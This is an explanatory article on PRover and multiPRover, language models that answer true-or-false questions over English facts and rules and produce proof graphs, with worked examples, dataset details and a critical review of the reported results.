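# PRover and multiPRover: models that give proofs with their answers to questions about written rules

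## The task: answering questions from rules written in English

PRover and multiPRover are language models that answer true-or-false questions about a short list of facts and rules in English, and give a proof with each answer. Swarnadeep Saha, Mohit Bansal and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill presented PRover in 2020 and multiPRover in 2021. An earlier model could already answer such questions almost perfectly, but it gave only "true" or "false". Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *PROVER*, argued that people could not use such a model reliably unless it also produced a rationale.

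The earlier model is RuleTakers, which Clark, Tafjord and Richardson built at the Allen Institute for AI and described in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020). Since the 1950s, AI researchers have wanted to give a machine explicit knowledge and have it work out what follows. They usually translate the knowledge into formal logic and run a theorem prover on it. This tends to fail at the translation step, because few systems can reliably turn several sentences of English into a formal theory. RuleTakers skips that step. It takes a rule-base (facts and if-then rules written as English sentences) and a statement, and outputs true or false.

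One rule-base includes the facts "Bob is big" and "Bob is round" and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". The statement "Bob is green" is true because Bob is big, which makes him rough, and rough people are green. Another question may come with a rule-base in which big people are kind and nobody is green. The model therefore has to learn a general procedure for applying whatever rules it is given, since memorising particular rules doesn't help with new ones.

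### RuleTakers

RuleTakers is a version of RoBERTa-large, a neural network with about 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. RoBERTa's makers trained it in 2019 to fill in missing words in a large body of English text, and it learned a good deal about the language that way. Clark and colleagues then "fine-tuned" it, which means they continued its training on examples of particular tasks. They used RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension exams, and then their own rule questions.

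RoBERTa splits its input into words and pieces of words and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each piece. Each of these per-word vectors depends on both the word and the rest of the input, so "big" gets a different vector in a fact about Bob than in a rule about big people. The input also starts with an artificial marker called CLS, which doesn't represent a word. Its vector depends on the whole input, and fine-tuning turns it into a summary of the rule-base and the statement. RuleTakers answers using only the CLS vector, which a final layer converts into a single number. A number above zero means "true". PRover would later build its proofs from the per-word vectors.

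In 2020 this simple arrangement scored 99.2% on the test questions of DU5, the dataset whose proofs chain up to five rules, where guessing would get 50%. A model trained on chains of at most three rules still got 97.6% of the five-rule questions right. One trained only on looking up facts scored 53.5% on the whole DU5 test set. To check that the questions were not trivially easy, Clark and colleagues also ran a simpler neural network, which scored only 64.1% on DU5. RoBERTa's earlier training on English also mattered. When the team systematically swapped every word in the three-rule dataset for a random one, so that the sentences had no grammar left, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3%.

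They claimed only that the network's answers match those of a formal reasoner, and left open whether the network was "reasoning" in any deeper sense.

### What counts as true, and what counts as a proof

Every question in the data is answered true or false, never "unknown", because the task uses the closed-world assumption, under which whatever does not follow from the rule-base is false. In the example above, "Bob is kind" is false because nothing there leads to it.

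Negation as failure (NAF) applies the same idea inside a rule. The condition "not s" holds if every attempt to derive s fails. People read timetables this way, concluding that there is no 9:40 train if none is listed, but in ordinary language the results can be strange. Clark and colleagues give the example "If my car does not have gas then it is not working". From that sentence alone, their model will answer that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas.

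The depth of a proof is the number of rule applications chained in it. At depth 0, the statement is among the facts and the model only has to find it. If a statement has several proofs, Clark and colleagues label the question with the depth of the shallowest. They also assign a depth to an unprovable statement, measured along the shallowest branch of the search that fails.

Saha and colleagues turn each recorded proof into a graph whose nodes are the facts and rules the proof uses. An arrow runs from a fact to a rule when the fact meets one of the rule's conditions, and from one rule to another when the second uses the first's conclusion. The graph leaves out these conclusions, so a reader has to work them out. All negated conditions that hold because the statement they negate can't be proved share one special node, labelled NAF (negation as failure).

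The correct proofs in the dataset, the gold proofs, come in three kinds:

- A successful proof uses only facts and rules. It can go with the answer "false", if what it derives is the opposite of the statement. In one circuit, a fact and a rule together yield "The wire is conducting", and this makes the answer to the question false.
- A successful proof with NAF also relies on at least one thing that the rule-base fails to establish. (Saha and colleagues print this heading over the plain successful proof too, evidently by mistake.)
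- A failed proof belongs to a statement that does not follow. Its graph shows the shallowest branch on which the attempt breaks down.

### A circuit worked by hand

The appendix to the PRover paper has an example with three facts about an electric circuit:

- F1: The circuit has the battery.
- F2: The switch is on.
- F3: The circuit has the bell.

There are eleven rules. The ones that matter here are, in shortened form:

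- R1: battery → powered
- R6: has the switch, and the switch is on → complete
- R7: does not have the switch → complete
- R8: powered and complete → current runs
- R10: current runs, and has the bell → bell rings
- R11: current runs, and has the radio → radio plays

The statement is "The current runs through the circuit". Only R8 can prove it, and R8 requires the circuit to be both powered and complete. The circuit is powered because F1 meets the condition of R1. Two rules could show that it is complete. R6 requires the circuit to have a switch, and no fact or rule provides one, so R6 doesn't apply even though F2 meets its other condition. R7 requires the circuit *not* to have a switch, and this condition holds by NAF because we can't prove that the circuit has one.

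The proof is therefore F1 → R1 → R8 together with NAF → R7 → R8. It has five nodes, four arrows and a depth of 2, and the answer is true.

Proving "The bell is ringing" takes one more step. Arrows from R8 and F3 into R10 complete the proof, which has depth 3. "The radio is playing" is false because only R11 could prove it, and the circuit doesn't have the radio that R11 requires.

F2 will have confused most readers, because it describes the switch as on in a circuit that has no switch. This can happen because Clark and colleagues generate the circuits by including "has a switch" and "the switch is on" independently, each with probability one half. About a quarter of the circuits should therefore include the second statement without the first. A person would take F2 as good evidence for a switch and use R6 to prove that the circuit is complete. That proof would reach the same answer, but it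 would be wrong by the rules of the task.

The example also shows why logicians call NAF "non-monotonic". With NAF, learning something new can take away a conclusion already reached, which never happens in ordinary deduction. Deleting F2 leaves the current running, since the proof never used that fact. But adding "The circuit has the switch" stops the current, because R7 no longer applies and R6 is then missing its second condition.

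### Making the data

A program generated most of the questions. It starts by creating a small random theory in logical notation, with 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules (1 to 8, according to the same paper's appendix). Half the theories only give people attributes, as in "Alan is blue". The other half also include relations between animals, such as "The cat chases the dog". Each half has a version that allows negation and one that doesn't, and each of the four combinations supplies 25,000 of a dataset's 100,000 questions. A rule can have at most one variable, such as "someone" in "If someone is young and round". This keeps the English readable but excludes ordinary rules such as "the father of your father is your grandfather".

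Next the program runs exhaustive forward inference. It applies every rule that fits, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears, recording all the proofs. It discards theories that contradict themselves or never reach the depth the dataset requires. It is also meant to discard theories in which conclusions depend on each other through negation in a circle. For example, the rules "If Bob is not red then Bob is blue" and "If Bob is not blue then Bob is red" allow Bob to be either color but don't determine which.

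The program generates the questions from this inference. At each depth, it picks one conclusion as a true statement and negates a conclusion of the same depth to make a false one. It then adds an equal number of questions about statements that do not follow, and negates half of these, which makes them true. A theory with maximum depth d yields up to 4(d + 1) questions, or 24 for DU5, balanced between true and false. Simple templates turn everything into English.

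Clark and colleagues put 70% of the questions into training, 10% into development and 20% into the test set, and no theory appears in more than one of the three. The test theories are therefore new to the model, although they use the same names, adjectives and sentence patterns as the training theories. The DU5 test set also leans towards easy questions. Of its 20,192 questions, 6,299 are lookups and only 2,003 have depth 5, so a model can get a high overall score while doing poorly on the questions that need the deepest proofs.

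### Two harder tests

Birds-Electricity is used only for testing. People wrote its rules, using vocabulary the model has not seen in training. The birds part is a well-known logic puzzle about exceptions (birds fly unless they are abnormal, and ostriches are abnormal), with 40 questions in each of two wordings. The electricity part has four sets of rules about circuits, with 5, 6, 11 and 12 rules, and the worked example above comes from the third. The fourth set accounts for 4,224 of the 5,270 questions in Birds-Electricity, so the overall score mostly measures performance on those 12 rules.

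RuleTakers did worst on that list of a dozen hand-written rules. After training on DU5 it scored 76.7% there, while a version trained only on proofs of depth 0 and 1 scored 97.5%. Clark and colleagues found that nearly all the errors of the models trained on deeper proofs occurred when the statement was the conclusion of a rule whose conditions did not hold. Typically, the statement's subject was also not the subject of any of those conditions. The random generator hardly ever produced such cases, so the 99% score on the synthetic questions did not reveal this weakness.

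ParaRules tests models on looser English. Clark and colleagues showed crowdworkers template sentences, grouped by person, and asked for creative rewordings. One worker reworded the facts that Alan is blue, rough and young as "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." They used these rewordings to build about 2,000 theories, none with negation, and 40,000 questions about them. RuleTakers scored 66.6% without any training on the reworded sentences, and 98.8% after training on DU3 and ParaRules together. The test stretches the idea of deduction a little, since one rewording gives Charlie green teeth and the model must infer that Charlie is green. Because each reworded passage covers several facts, a ParaRules proof has whole groups of facts as its nodes.

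### Faults in the original data

Clark and colleagues meant their theories to follow Datalog, a standard logic-programming language, but some of the theories with negation did not. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020), a paper on a later proof-writing system, reports three ways in which these theories differ from Datalog.

Some theories contained negated facts such as "Bob is not red", or rules with negated conclusions. Under the closed-world assumption these are redundant, and Datalog forbids them. Other theories had rules like "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy". To apply this rule, one has to know who "someone" could be, which depends on the whole theory and isn't stated in any of its sentences. The most serious fault for scoring was a bug in the check for circular negation. It let through a few theories with more than one valid set of answers, so a model could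 give a defensible answer and still be marked wrong.

Tafjord and colleagues generated new theories without these faults, but PRover and multiPRover were scored on the original version. The faults probably did little damage. Half of the synthetic questions, and all of ParaRules, involve no negation, and Tafjord and colleagues describe the violations as occasional, though they give no count. RuleTakers' 99.2% on the faulty DU5 also suggests this, since a model could hardly score that high if many of the recorded answers were arbitrary. That score is weaker evidence about the proofs, because RuleTakers didn't have to produce any.

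## PRover: one proof graph with each answer

PRover has three classifiers. One answers the question the way RuleTakers does, and the other two score the possible nodes and arrows of a proof. A separate optimisation step then turns these scores into a graph. Saha and colleagues trained the three classifiers together on questions that came with the correct answer and a gold proof.

### One network, three classifiers

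Three small modules work from the vectors that a single RoBERTa-large computes for the rule-base and the statement.

The answer module uses only the CLS vector, as in RuleTakers.

The node module decides which facts and rules belong in the proof. For each one, it averages the vectors of the sentence's word pieces and turns the result into a probability that the sentence is part of the proof. The NAF node has no sentence, so the model computes its vector by applying a learned linear transformation to the CLS vector. Saha and colleagues reason that the CLS vector summarises everything that follows from the rule-base, and that what doesn't follow is a function of what does. The design doesn't guarantee that the CLS vector contains such a summary, but the NAF node worked well.

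For a possible arrow from node i to node j, the edge module joins the vectors t_i and t_j and their difference into one vector, [t_i, t_j, t_j − t_i], and uses it to compute the probability of the arrow. The reverse arrow gets a different vector, so its probability can differ. A linear layer could compute the difference itself, so the third part adds no information, though it may make direction easier to learn. The model needs to score both directions because two rules can each use the other's conclusion in one proof, for example when one of them applies first to the cat and later to the dog.

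In training, each module has a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the module gives the correct label a low probability. The total is a plain sum:

L = L_QA + L_Node + L_Edge

All three losses adjust the same RoBERTa. This shared model is the only link between the answer and the proof, since the answer module doesn't receive the proof as input.

Most possible arrows make no sense, so Saha and colleagues leave them out of the edge loss. They mask arrows from a node to itself, arrows that touch a node outside the gold proof, and arrows from a fact or rule into a fact. The circuit from the previous section has 3 facts, 11 rules and the NAF node, which makes 210 possible arrows between different nodes. Only 20 of these join two of the five nodes in the gold proof, and at most 17 remain after masking arrows into facts. The edge module therefore has to pick the four correct arrows from at most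 17, which is much easier than picking them from 210. The drawback is that the module isn't trained on superfluous nodes, which it has to handle whenever the node module picks one by mistake.

### From scores to a graph

At test time, PRover first fixes the set of nodes, using the node module's predictions. An integer linear program (ILP) then chooses the arrows. Let φ be the probability of an arrow according to the edge module, and let e be 1 if the program includes the arrow and 0 if it doesn't. The program maximises the sum of

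φe + (1 − φ)(1 − e)

over all possible arrows. An arrow thus contributes φ if it is in the graph and 1 − φ if it is not. Without constraints, the best choice would simply be to include every arrow with a probability above one half.

The constraints forbid arrows that touch an unselected node and arrows from a fact or rule into a fact. They also require the graph to be connected, regardless of the direction of the arrows. A linear program can contain only linear equations and inequalities, so Saha and colleagues express connectivity as a flow problem, a standard technique in graph theory.

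The arrows are like water pipes. A source pumps |N| units of water into one of the nodes, where |N| is the number of nodes. Each node can drain at most one unit and must pass on the rest. Water can run through a pipe in either direction, but only if the program has included that arrow. All |N| units can drain away only if water reaches every node, which requires the graph to be connected.

Here is how this works on the circuit, where the statement is "The current runs through the circuit". Suppose the node module correctly picks F1, R1, R7, R8 and NAF, and the edge module produces the following probabilities, which are invented for this example:

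- F1 → R1: 0.97
- R1 → R8: 0.94
- NAF → R7: 0.91
- R7 → R8: 0.45
- NAF → R8: 0.20
- all other arrows: 0.05 or less

A cut-off at one half would keep the first three arrows and leave the graph in two pieces, F1 → R1 → R8 and NAF → R7. If five units of flow then enter at F1, F1, R1 and R8 drain one each, but the other two units can't reach the second piece, so the program must add an arrow between the pieces. Including R7 → R8 adds 0.45 to the total, while leaving it out would add 0.55, so including it lowers the total by 0.10. Adding NAF → R8 would lower the total by 0.60, and any other arrow would lower it by at least 0.90. The program therefore includes R7 → R8, which completes the gold proof. The two remaining units flow backwards along this arrow to R7, which drains one and passes the other to NAF.

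Saha and colleagues call graphs that satisfy these constraints "valid", but this only means well-formed. Suppose the node module had picked F2 and R6 instead of NAF and R7. The graph F1 → R1 → R8 with F2 → R6 → R8 is connected and has no arrows into facts, so it satisfies every constraint. It is still wrong, because the circuit has no switch. The program has no information about a rule's conditions, so it can't check whether anything meets them. It also can't correct the set of nodes. If the node module adds an irrelevant fact, the connectivity constraint forces the program to attach that fact somewhere in the proof.

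Tafjord and colleagues call this step "heuristic assembly". In the code that Saha and colleagues released, a separate script does this after the network has saved its scores to files. The step also takes time. Qu, Cao and colleagues (2022) timed PRover against IBR, their system from *Interpretable Proof Generation via Iterative Backward Reasoning*. IBR was faster even though it builds a proof one node at a time, working backwards from the question, and they attribute the difference to PRover's constraints.

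### Results on the synthetic questions

On the DU5 test set in 2020, PRover got 99.3% of the answers and 87.1% of the proofs right. RuleTakers got 99.2% of the answers right. A proof counts as correct if it exactly matches any of the gold proofs, so a single wrong arrow makes the whole proof wrong.

| Depth | Answers right (%) | Node sets right (%) | Proofs right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.6 | 98.4 |
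| 1 | 99.0 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 85.9 | 84.8 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 77.7 | 72.5 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 76.0 | 65.1 |
| All | 99.3 | 89.2 | 87.1 |

PRover's answers stay almost as accurate as depth increases, but its proofs get steadily worse. This is partly because the scoring is strict and deeper proofs have more arrows to get wrong. At depth 5, PRover found on average six of the seven arrows in a proof. If it missed arrows at random, only about 34% of these proofs would be perfect. In fact 65% are, so the mistakes must be concentrated in the other third, which miss about three arrows each on average.

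Saha and colleagues examined the errors at depth 5. In 42% of the wrong node sets, the only fault was missing nodes, and in 25% it was extra nodes. The rest had both faults. The pattern was reversed for arrows, where the only fault was extra arrows in 35% of the wrong sets and missing arrows in 21%. The model was right about the NAF node 95% of the time. It almost never confused the direction of an arrow, and direction was the only mistake in just one case.

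Later systems did better on deep proofs. IBR reached 81.7% at depth 5 and ProofWriter 86.4%, though ProofWriter was about thirty times as large as PRover. Both build a proof piece by piece, so each choice can depend on the earlier ones, whereas PRover's edge module scores every arrow separately and only the ILP handles them jointly.

### Which parts matter

Saha and colleagues also tested versions of PRover with parts removed. The answers stayed between 99.3% and 99.5% in all of them, but the proofs did not:

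| Version | Proofs right on DU5 (%) |
|---|---|
| Full PRover | 87.1 |
| Random vector for NAF | 81.7 |
| No masking in training, no ILP | 81.9 |
| No masking in training, with ILP | 82.9 |
| ILP without the connectivity constraint | 87.0 |

The NAF vector matters a lot, considering that the NAF node appears in only about 9% of the data. Masking matters about as much. Without masking, the model loses five points, and adding the ILP recovers only one of them.

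The connectivity constraint takes up most of the mathematics in the paper but adds only 0.1 points. Without it, PRover produced just 57 disconnected graphs on more than 20,000 questions. The network had learned to produce connected proofs from the training examples alone, so cases like the one worked through above are rare.

Saha and colleagues also trained a much simpler model, a random forest (a standard classifier made of many decision trees), to predict arrows from features such as the number of words two sentences share. It got 47% of the arrow sets right, compared with 87.5% for PRover. Word overlap is the same in both directions, so it gives little indication of which way an arrow should point.

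### Less data and looser English

PRover also needs more training data for proofs than for answers. With 10,000 training questions instead of the full 70,000, it got 87.1% of the answers and 44.0% of the proofs right. With 30,000, it got 97.8% and 72.5% right. Saha and colleagues conclude that learning from proofs can compensate for a lack of training questions. This may be true, but they don't report how RuleTakers does with the same 30,000 questions, so we can't compare the two models' answers.

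On ParaRules, the questions that crowdworkers reworded, PRover got 98.4% of the answers and 95.4% of the proofs correct after training on both DU3 and ParaRules. Proof accuracy is higher than on DU5 mainly because the questions are easier. Two thirds have depth 0 or 1, and only 142 of 8,008 have depth 4, where proof accuracy drops to 76.1%.

Without any reworded sentences in training, PRover did badly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation*, took PRover trained on DU5 and tested it on ParaRules. It got 53.6% of the answers right, barely better than guessing and well below the 66.6% that RuleTakers had scored under the same conditions. Strangely, PRover scored 73.6% on this test when they trained it on only a twentieth of the DU5 rule-bases. Scores on unfamiliar material can evidently swing by 20 points for reasons that have little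 to do with the design of the model. This is worth keeping in mind for the two results that Saha and colleagues emphasise most, because both concern unfamiliar material and all their experiments use a single random seed. (The seed fixes the random choices in training, and repeating a run with other seeds shows how much the score depends on luck.)

### The gain on Birds-Electricity

After training on DU5, PRover correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about the hand-written bird and circuit rules, and RuleTakers answered 80.1%. PRover also got 80.7% of the proofs right.

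The whole gain comes from Electricity4, the large set with 12 rules. PRover scored 84.8% there and RuleTakers 76.7%, a difference of about 340 questions. On the other 1,046 questions, PRover gave about eight fewer correct answers than RuleTakers.

RuleTakers' errors on this set come from the gap in the training data that Clark and colleagues identified. The rule "If a current runs through a bell then the bell is ringing" fits their description because the subject of its condition is the current, while its conclusion is about the bell. When no current runs, the model should answer that the bell is not ringing, but it often doesn't. Training on deeper questions made this worse, and RuleTakers' score fell from 97.5% after DU1 to 93.6% after DU2, 86.0% after DU3 and 76.7% after DU5. When trained on questions of depth 0 and 1, without any proofs, RuleTakers beat PRover by almost 13 points.

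Training on proofs may still have helped a little. IBR, which also learns from gold proofs, scored 84.1% on Electricity4, and the version of ProofWriter that writes the whole proof at once scored 83.3%. These two systems and PRover are quite different, yet all three beat RuleTakers by a similar margin. But better answers don't always come with better proofs. PRobr, built by Sun and colleagues, computes its answer from the predicted proof as well as the text. It got 95.6% of the Electricity4 answers right but only 77.7% of the proofs, fewer than PRover's 80.6%. PRover probably leads RuleTakers because it is less affected by a particular gap in the training data, so its lead is poor evidence that it reasons better about new subjects in general.

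### The gain from shallow training

Saha and colleagues also tested the effect of depth by training PRover on the shallower datasets and evaluating it on all of DU5. The table gives the answer results for PRover and three other systems, and the last column gives the results for PRover's proofs.

| Training data | RuleTakers answers (%) | PRover answers (%) | IBR answers (%) | PRobr answers (%) | PRover proofs (%) |
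|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DU0 | 53.5 | 68.7 | 53.5 | 56.9 | 44.4 |
| DU1 | 63.5 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 97.7 | 63.8 |
| DU2 | 83.9 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 99.9 | 72.6 |
| DU3 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 79.1 |

PRover's lead over RuleTakers is about 15 points after training on DU0, 10 after DU1, 6 after DU2 and none after DU3. The proofs don't generalise as well as the answers. A model that got every proof right up to its training depth and none beyond it would score 31%, 53%, 68% and 79% in the four rows. PRover scores only somewhat higher than this in the first three rows, and level with it in the last.

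Saha and colleagues attribute PRover's lead to the extra supervision from proofs and to the model's tendency to base its predictions on them. This is hard to believe for DU0, where the lead is largest. The proofs in DU0 involve no chaining of rules, so a model can't learn chaining from them. IBR trained on the same kind of proofs and scored 53.5%, the same as RuleTakers.

That number arises because a model trained only on lookups learns to call every fact false unless the rule-base states it, as Clark and colleagues noticed. This shortcut works perfectly on DU0 but fails on deeper questions. Two other networks that they trained on DU0, BERT and ESIM, also scored exactly 53.5% on DU5. PRover must have learned something slightly different. But nothing in DU0 penalises the shortcut or rewards an alternative, so whether a model learns it could easily depend on the random seed.

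The evidence that proofs help is stronger at DU1, where the three networks without proofs (RuleTakers, BERT and ESIM) scored between 63.5% and 66.4% and the three systems with proofs scored at least 73.1%. PRobr's 97.7% suggests that how a system uses its proofs matters far more than whether it trains on them. At DU2 the evidence is less clear again, because BERT scored 90.6% without proofs, a point more than PRover.

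Unlike RuleTakers, PRover also skips the extra training on the RACE reading exams. Saha and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage, but it means that the comparison between the two models changes two things at once. Their tests with parts removed don't separate the effects of these changes, because they used only DU5, where every version answers almost perfectly, and because the version without proofs is RuleTakers itself.

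The missing experiment would train PRover's answer module alone on DU0, DU1 and DU2, without RACE and with several seeds. It would have needed little compute, since a full PRover run took at most five passes through the data, each lasting two and a half hours on one graphics card.

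## multiPRover: several proofs for one question

PRover gives one proof per question, but some statements have several. Two rules may lead to the same conclusion, or the rule-base may state a fact that its rules also imply. In the synthetic datasets, up to 13% of questions have more than one gold proof, and at depth 5 the share is 23%. The number of proofs can get large because the ways to meet each of a rule's conditions multiply. If a rule has two conditions and each can be met in three ways, there are nine proofs. One training question in DU5 has 1,350 proofs, though the average is 1.45.

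In *MULTIPROVER*, Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021) set out to generate all the proofs for a question. They built two versions of their model, Multilabel and Iterative. Both keep PRover's answer module and its integer linear program (ILP) for choosing arrows.

### What the extra proofs add

Although one correct proof is enough to establish an answer, Saha and colleagues argue that several proofs make a model more interpretable because each gives a different rationale. Their best example is a question with three gold proofs. One is a single fact, F2, which is the statement in question. The other two derive that statement from other facts and rules. PRover returns the single-fact proof, which is correct but gives little evidence of whether the model can chain rules together. Iterative-multiPRover returns all three proofs.

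The full set of proofs also shows what the conclusion depends on. If someone deleted F2, a reader who had seen only the lookup would expect the statement to become false, but one who had seen all three proofs would know that it still follows. This tells the reader about the rule-base, but it explains the network's behavior only if the network's answers depend on its proofs.

### Why PRover can't just list its best three

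The obvious way to get several proofs is to use PRover itself to generate them. Saha and colleagues first trained it on every gold proof as a separate example and called this version PRover-all. At test time, they then took the three highest-scoring sets of nodes and used the ILP to add arrows to each.

The multiPRover paper scores predicted proofs by precision, the share of them that match a gold proof, and recall, the share of gold proofs that the model finds. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. If a question has three gold proofs and the model gives only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 1/2. The scores below are averages over all questions.

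The top-three method has a precision of 33.3% and a full accuracy of zero. Full accuracy now requires the right answer and exactly the right set of proofs, so giving three proofs for a question that has one always fails.

The extra proofs are so bad because of how PRover scores node sets. It uses the same formula that the ILP uses for arrows, so the best set contains every node with a probability above one half. Adding or removing a node with probability q lowers the score by |2q − 1|, which is smallest for the node whose probability is closest to one half. The second-best set therefore differs from the best set only in that node, and the third-best differs only in the node next closest to one half. These sets are usually the first proof with a node missing or an irrelevant fact added. A real alternative usually replaces at least one fact or rule with another, so it differs from the first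 proof by at least two nodes.

Saha and colleagues' figures imply that PRover-all's extra proofs are occasionally correct, although they write that these proofs are always incorrect. A precision of 33.3% means that on average one proof in each set of three is right. The first choice is right 85.9% of the time, so the other two are each right about 7% of the time on average.

They also tried two ways of choosing how many proofs to give. One trains a separate RoBERTa classifier to predict the number from the rule-base and the question. The other stops when the score drops by more than a threshold from one proof to the next. Both bring precision back above 80%, but neither beats the original PRover on F1, because most questions have only one proof, so one is usually the right number to give.

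### Two ways to generate a set

Multilabel makes a small change to PRover so that the node and edge classifiers output p probabilities for each node and arrow instead of one, where p is the maximum number of proofs. The first probability for each node and arrow belongs to the first proof, the second to the second proof, and so on. The model computes all p proofs at once from the same vectors, so it needs hardly any extra parameters or time. If a question has fewer than p gold proofs, empty graphs fill the remaining places, and the model has to learn to predict these too.

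Multilabel predicts each proof without using the others as input, which is a weakness because proofs of the same statement tend to overlap. Among the questions with four proofs, about 75% have at least one node and one arrow that appear in all four.

Iterative therefore produces proofs one after another. It starts with PRover's own node vectors N¹ and edge vectors E¹, which give the first proof. For the second, it computes new vectors using two additional transformer encoders (the same kind of network that RoBERTa is made of):

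N² = Transformer([N¹; T¹]W), E² = Transformer(E¹)

T¹ is a compressed version of the edge vectors. There is one edge vector for every pair of nodes, so the model uses learned matrices to reduce them to one per node. It then joins these to the node vectors, and the matrix W returns the result to the original size. The new node vectors therefore depend on both the nodes and the edges of the previous proof, while the new edge vectors depend only on the previous edge vectors. The process repeats until the model predicts an empty graph or reaches the maximum.

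Iterative passes along the vectors behind the previous proof, not the finished graph. The ILP runs afterwards, so any arrows it adds or drops don't affect the next proof.

### Matching predictions to gold proofs

A set of proofs has no order, so a model that produces proof B before proof A is not wrong just because the dataset lists A first. A loss that compared the proofs in order would still penalise the model heavily. Saha and colleagues instead use the Hungarian loss, which pairs each predicted proof with a different gold proof so that the total loss is as low as possible. The loss for a pair is the cross-entropy over its nodes plus the cross-entropy over its arrows.

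Here is an example with invented costs:

| | Gold proof A | Gold proof B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted proof 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Predicted proof 2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Pairing them in order costs 0.3 + 2.0 = 2.3. Crossing them over costs 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the loss is 0.9. Training then pushes prediction 1 towards B and prediction 2 towards A, which it already resembles. Starting with the cheapest single pair (1 with A) would have been a mistake, because it forces the expensive pair as well. In symbols, with π standing for a way of pairing them up:

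L = L_QA + min over π of Σᵢ [CE(nodesᵢ, gold nodes of π(i)) + CE(arrowsᵢ, gold arrows of π(i))]

With three proofs there are only six pairings, so a program could try them all. The Hungarian algorithm, after which the loss is named, finds the best pairing efficiently for larger sets too.

The pairing has to be one-to-one. A simpler loss, the Chamfer loss, compares each item with the closest item in the other set. Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019) point out in *Deep Set Prediction Networks* that it can't distinguish the set [a, a, b] from [a, b, b]. With this loss, multiPRover would incur no penalty for repeating a proof where it should have given an empty graph.

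### Results on DU5

Saha and colleagues set the maximum at three proofs, which covers 98% of the questions. These are the 2021 results on the DU5 test set:

| System | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Full accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRover | 87.1 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 81.2 |
| PRover-all | 85.9 | 82.8 | 83.7 | 80.3 |
| Top three | 33.3 | 86.7 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| Top proofs, number predicted | 83.9 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 77.3 |
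| Top proofs, score threshold | 83.0 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 77.2 |
| Multilabel | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 83.8 |
| Iterative | 89.1 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 85.5 |

All of them get at least 99.3% of the answers right.

In the PRover paper, Saha and colleagues reported a full accuracy of 87.1%, giving credit for matching any one gold proof. The multiPRover paper reports the same 87.1% as PRover's precision. PRover's full accuracy is lower there because a single proof no longer gets credit when the dataset has several for a question.

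About 13% of the test questions have several gold proofs, and PRover can't get full credit on any of them. Its 81.2% must therefore come from the other 87%, where it gets about 94% right. The 5.9-point difference between the two figures comes from questions where it found one proof out of several, which are only about 44% of the questions with several gold proofs. So PRover usually fails to find even one proof when there are several. These questions tend to be deeper, and PRover's training also treats one gold proof as correct and the others as errors.

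Iterative's full accuracy is 4.3 points higher than PRover's. If it does at least as well as PRover on questions with a single proof, it gets the complete set of proofs right for at most a third of the questions with several proofs. Saha and colleagues don't report this figure separately, although they built the model for these questions.

They do break the results down by depth:

| Depth | Questions with several proofs (%) | PRover-all F1 (%) | Multilabel F1 (%) | Iterative F1 (%) |
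|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| 2 | 15.7 | 80.8 | 86.1 | 87.1 |
| 3 | 17.7 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 83.0 |
| 4 | 19.9 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 23.1 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 70.6 |

Iterative's lead over Multilabel grows from 0.4 points at depth 0 to 5.7 at depth 5. Saha and colleagues take this as evidence that conditioning each proof on the previous one helps with deep questions. But Iterative's lead over PRover-all, which gives only one proof, is smallest at depth 5, where questions most often have several proofs. Multilabel scores below PRover-all at that depth.

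### Other datasets

Every question in Birds-Electricity has exactly one gold proof, so extra proofs can only lower a model's score. After training on DU5, PRover had an F1 of 80.7% on these questions, Multilabel 78.8% and Iterative 82.3%. Iterative had evidently learned when to stop generating proofs. Saha and colleagues suggest that training on overlapping proofs teaches it which facts and rules are essential and which are only sometimes useful, but they don't test this explanation.

 

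Iterative's lead of 1.6 points over PRover is weak evidence, since it amounts to about 85 questions in a dataset dominated by Electricity4. Saha and colleagues report that the corresponding gain in full accuracy is statistically significant, but their test resamples only the questions, and they again used a single random seed.

On the reworded English of ParaRules, Iterative reached an F1 of 96.0%, Multilabel 95.2% and PRover-all 93.0%. Iterative needs a lot of training data to outperform Multilabel. With 10,000 training questions from DU5, both versions of multiPRover scored about 41%, and Iterative's lead reached 1.7 points only with all 70,000.

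### Where the gain comes from

Iterative scores better than PRover and Multilabel and has about twice as many parameters (742 million, compared with 361 million each), but the extra parameters evidently help little without the right loss. When Saha and colleagues replaced the Hungarian loss with one that compares proofs in order, Iterative's F1 on the validation data (a separate set for tuning models) fell from 89.0% to 85.6%, almost the same as PRover's 85.5%.

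This doesn't explain why Iterative beats Multilabel, since both use the Hungarian loss. Iterative conditions each proof on the previous one, but it also has twice as many parameters. Removing the edge vectors from the node conditioning lowered F1 by only half a point, but that version still used the previous proof's node vectors. Separating the two effects would require testing Multilabel with encoders as large as Iterative's and nothing passed from one proof to the next.

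A perfect system that gave only one proof per question would have a recall of 92% on DU5. Iterative, which can give three, has a recall of 89%, so most of its remaining errors have little to do with the number of proofs. Of its wrong proofs, 58% have more nodes and arrows than the gold proof.

Limiting multiPRover to three proofs does little harm on this data. Raising the limit to five lowered validation F1 slightly, to 88.5% for Iterative and 86.6% for Multilabel. multiPRover can't give a complete set for the 2% of questions with more than three proofs, but a complete set can contain as many as 1,350, which is more than most people would want to read.

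### Whether several proofs help people

Saha and colleagues never tested whether people understand the model better when they see several proofs. Studies of other kinds of explanation give mixed evidence.

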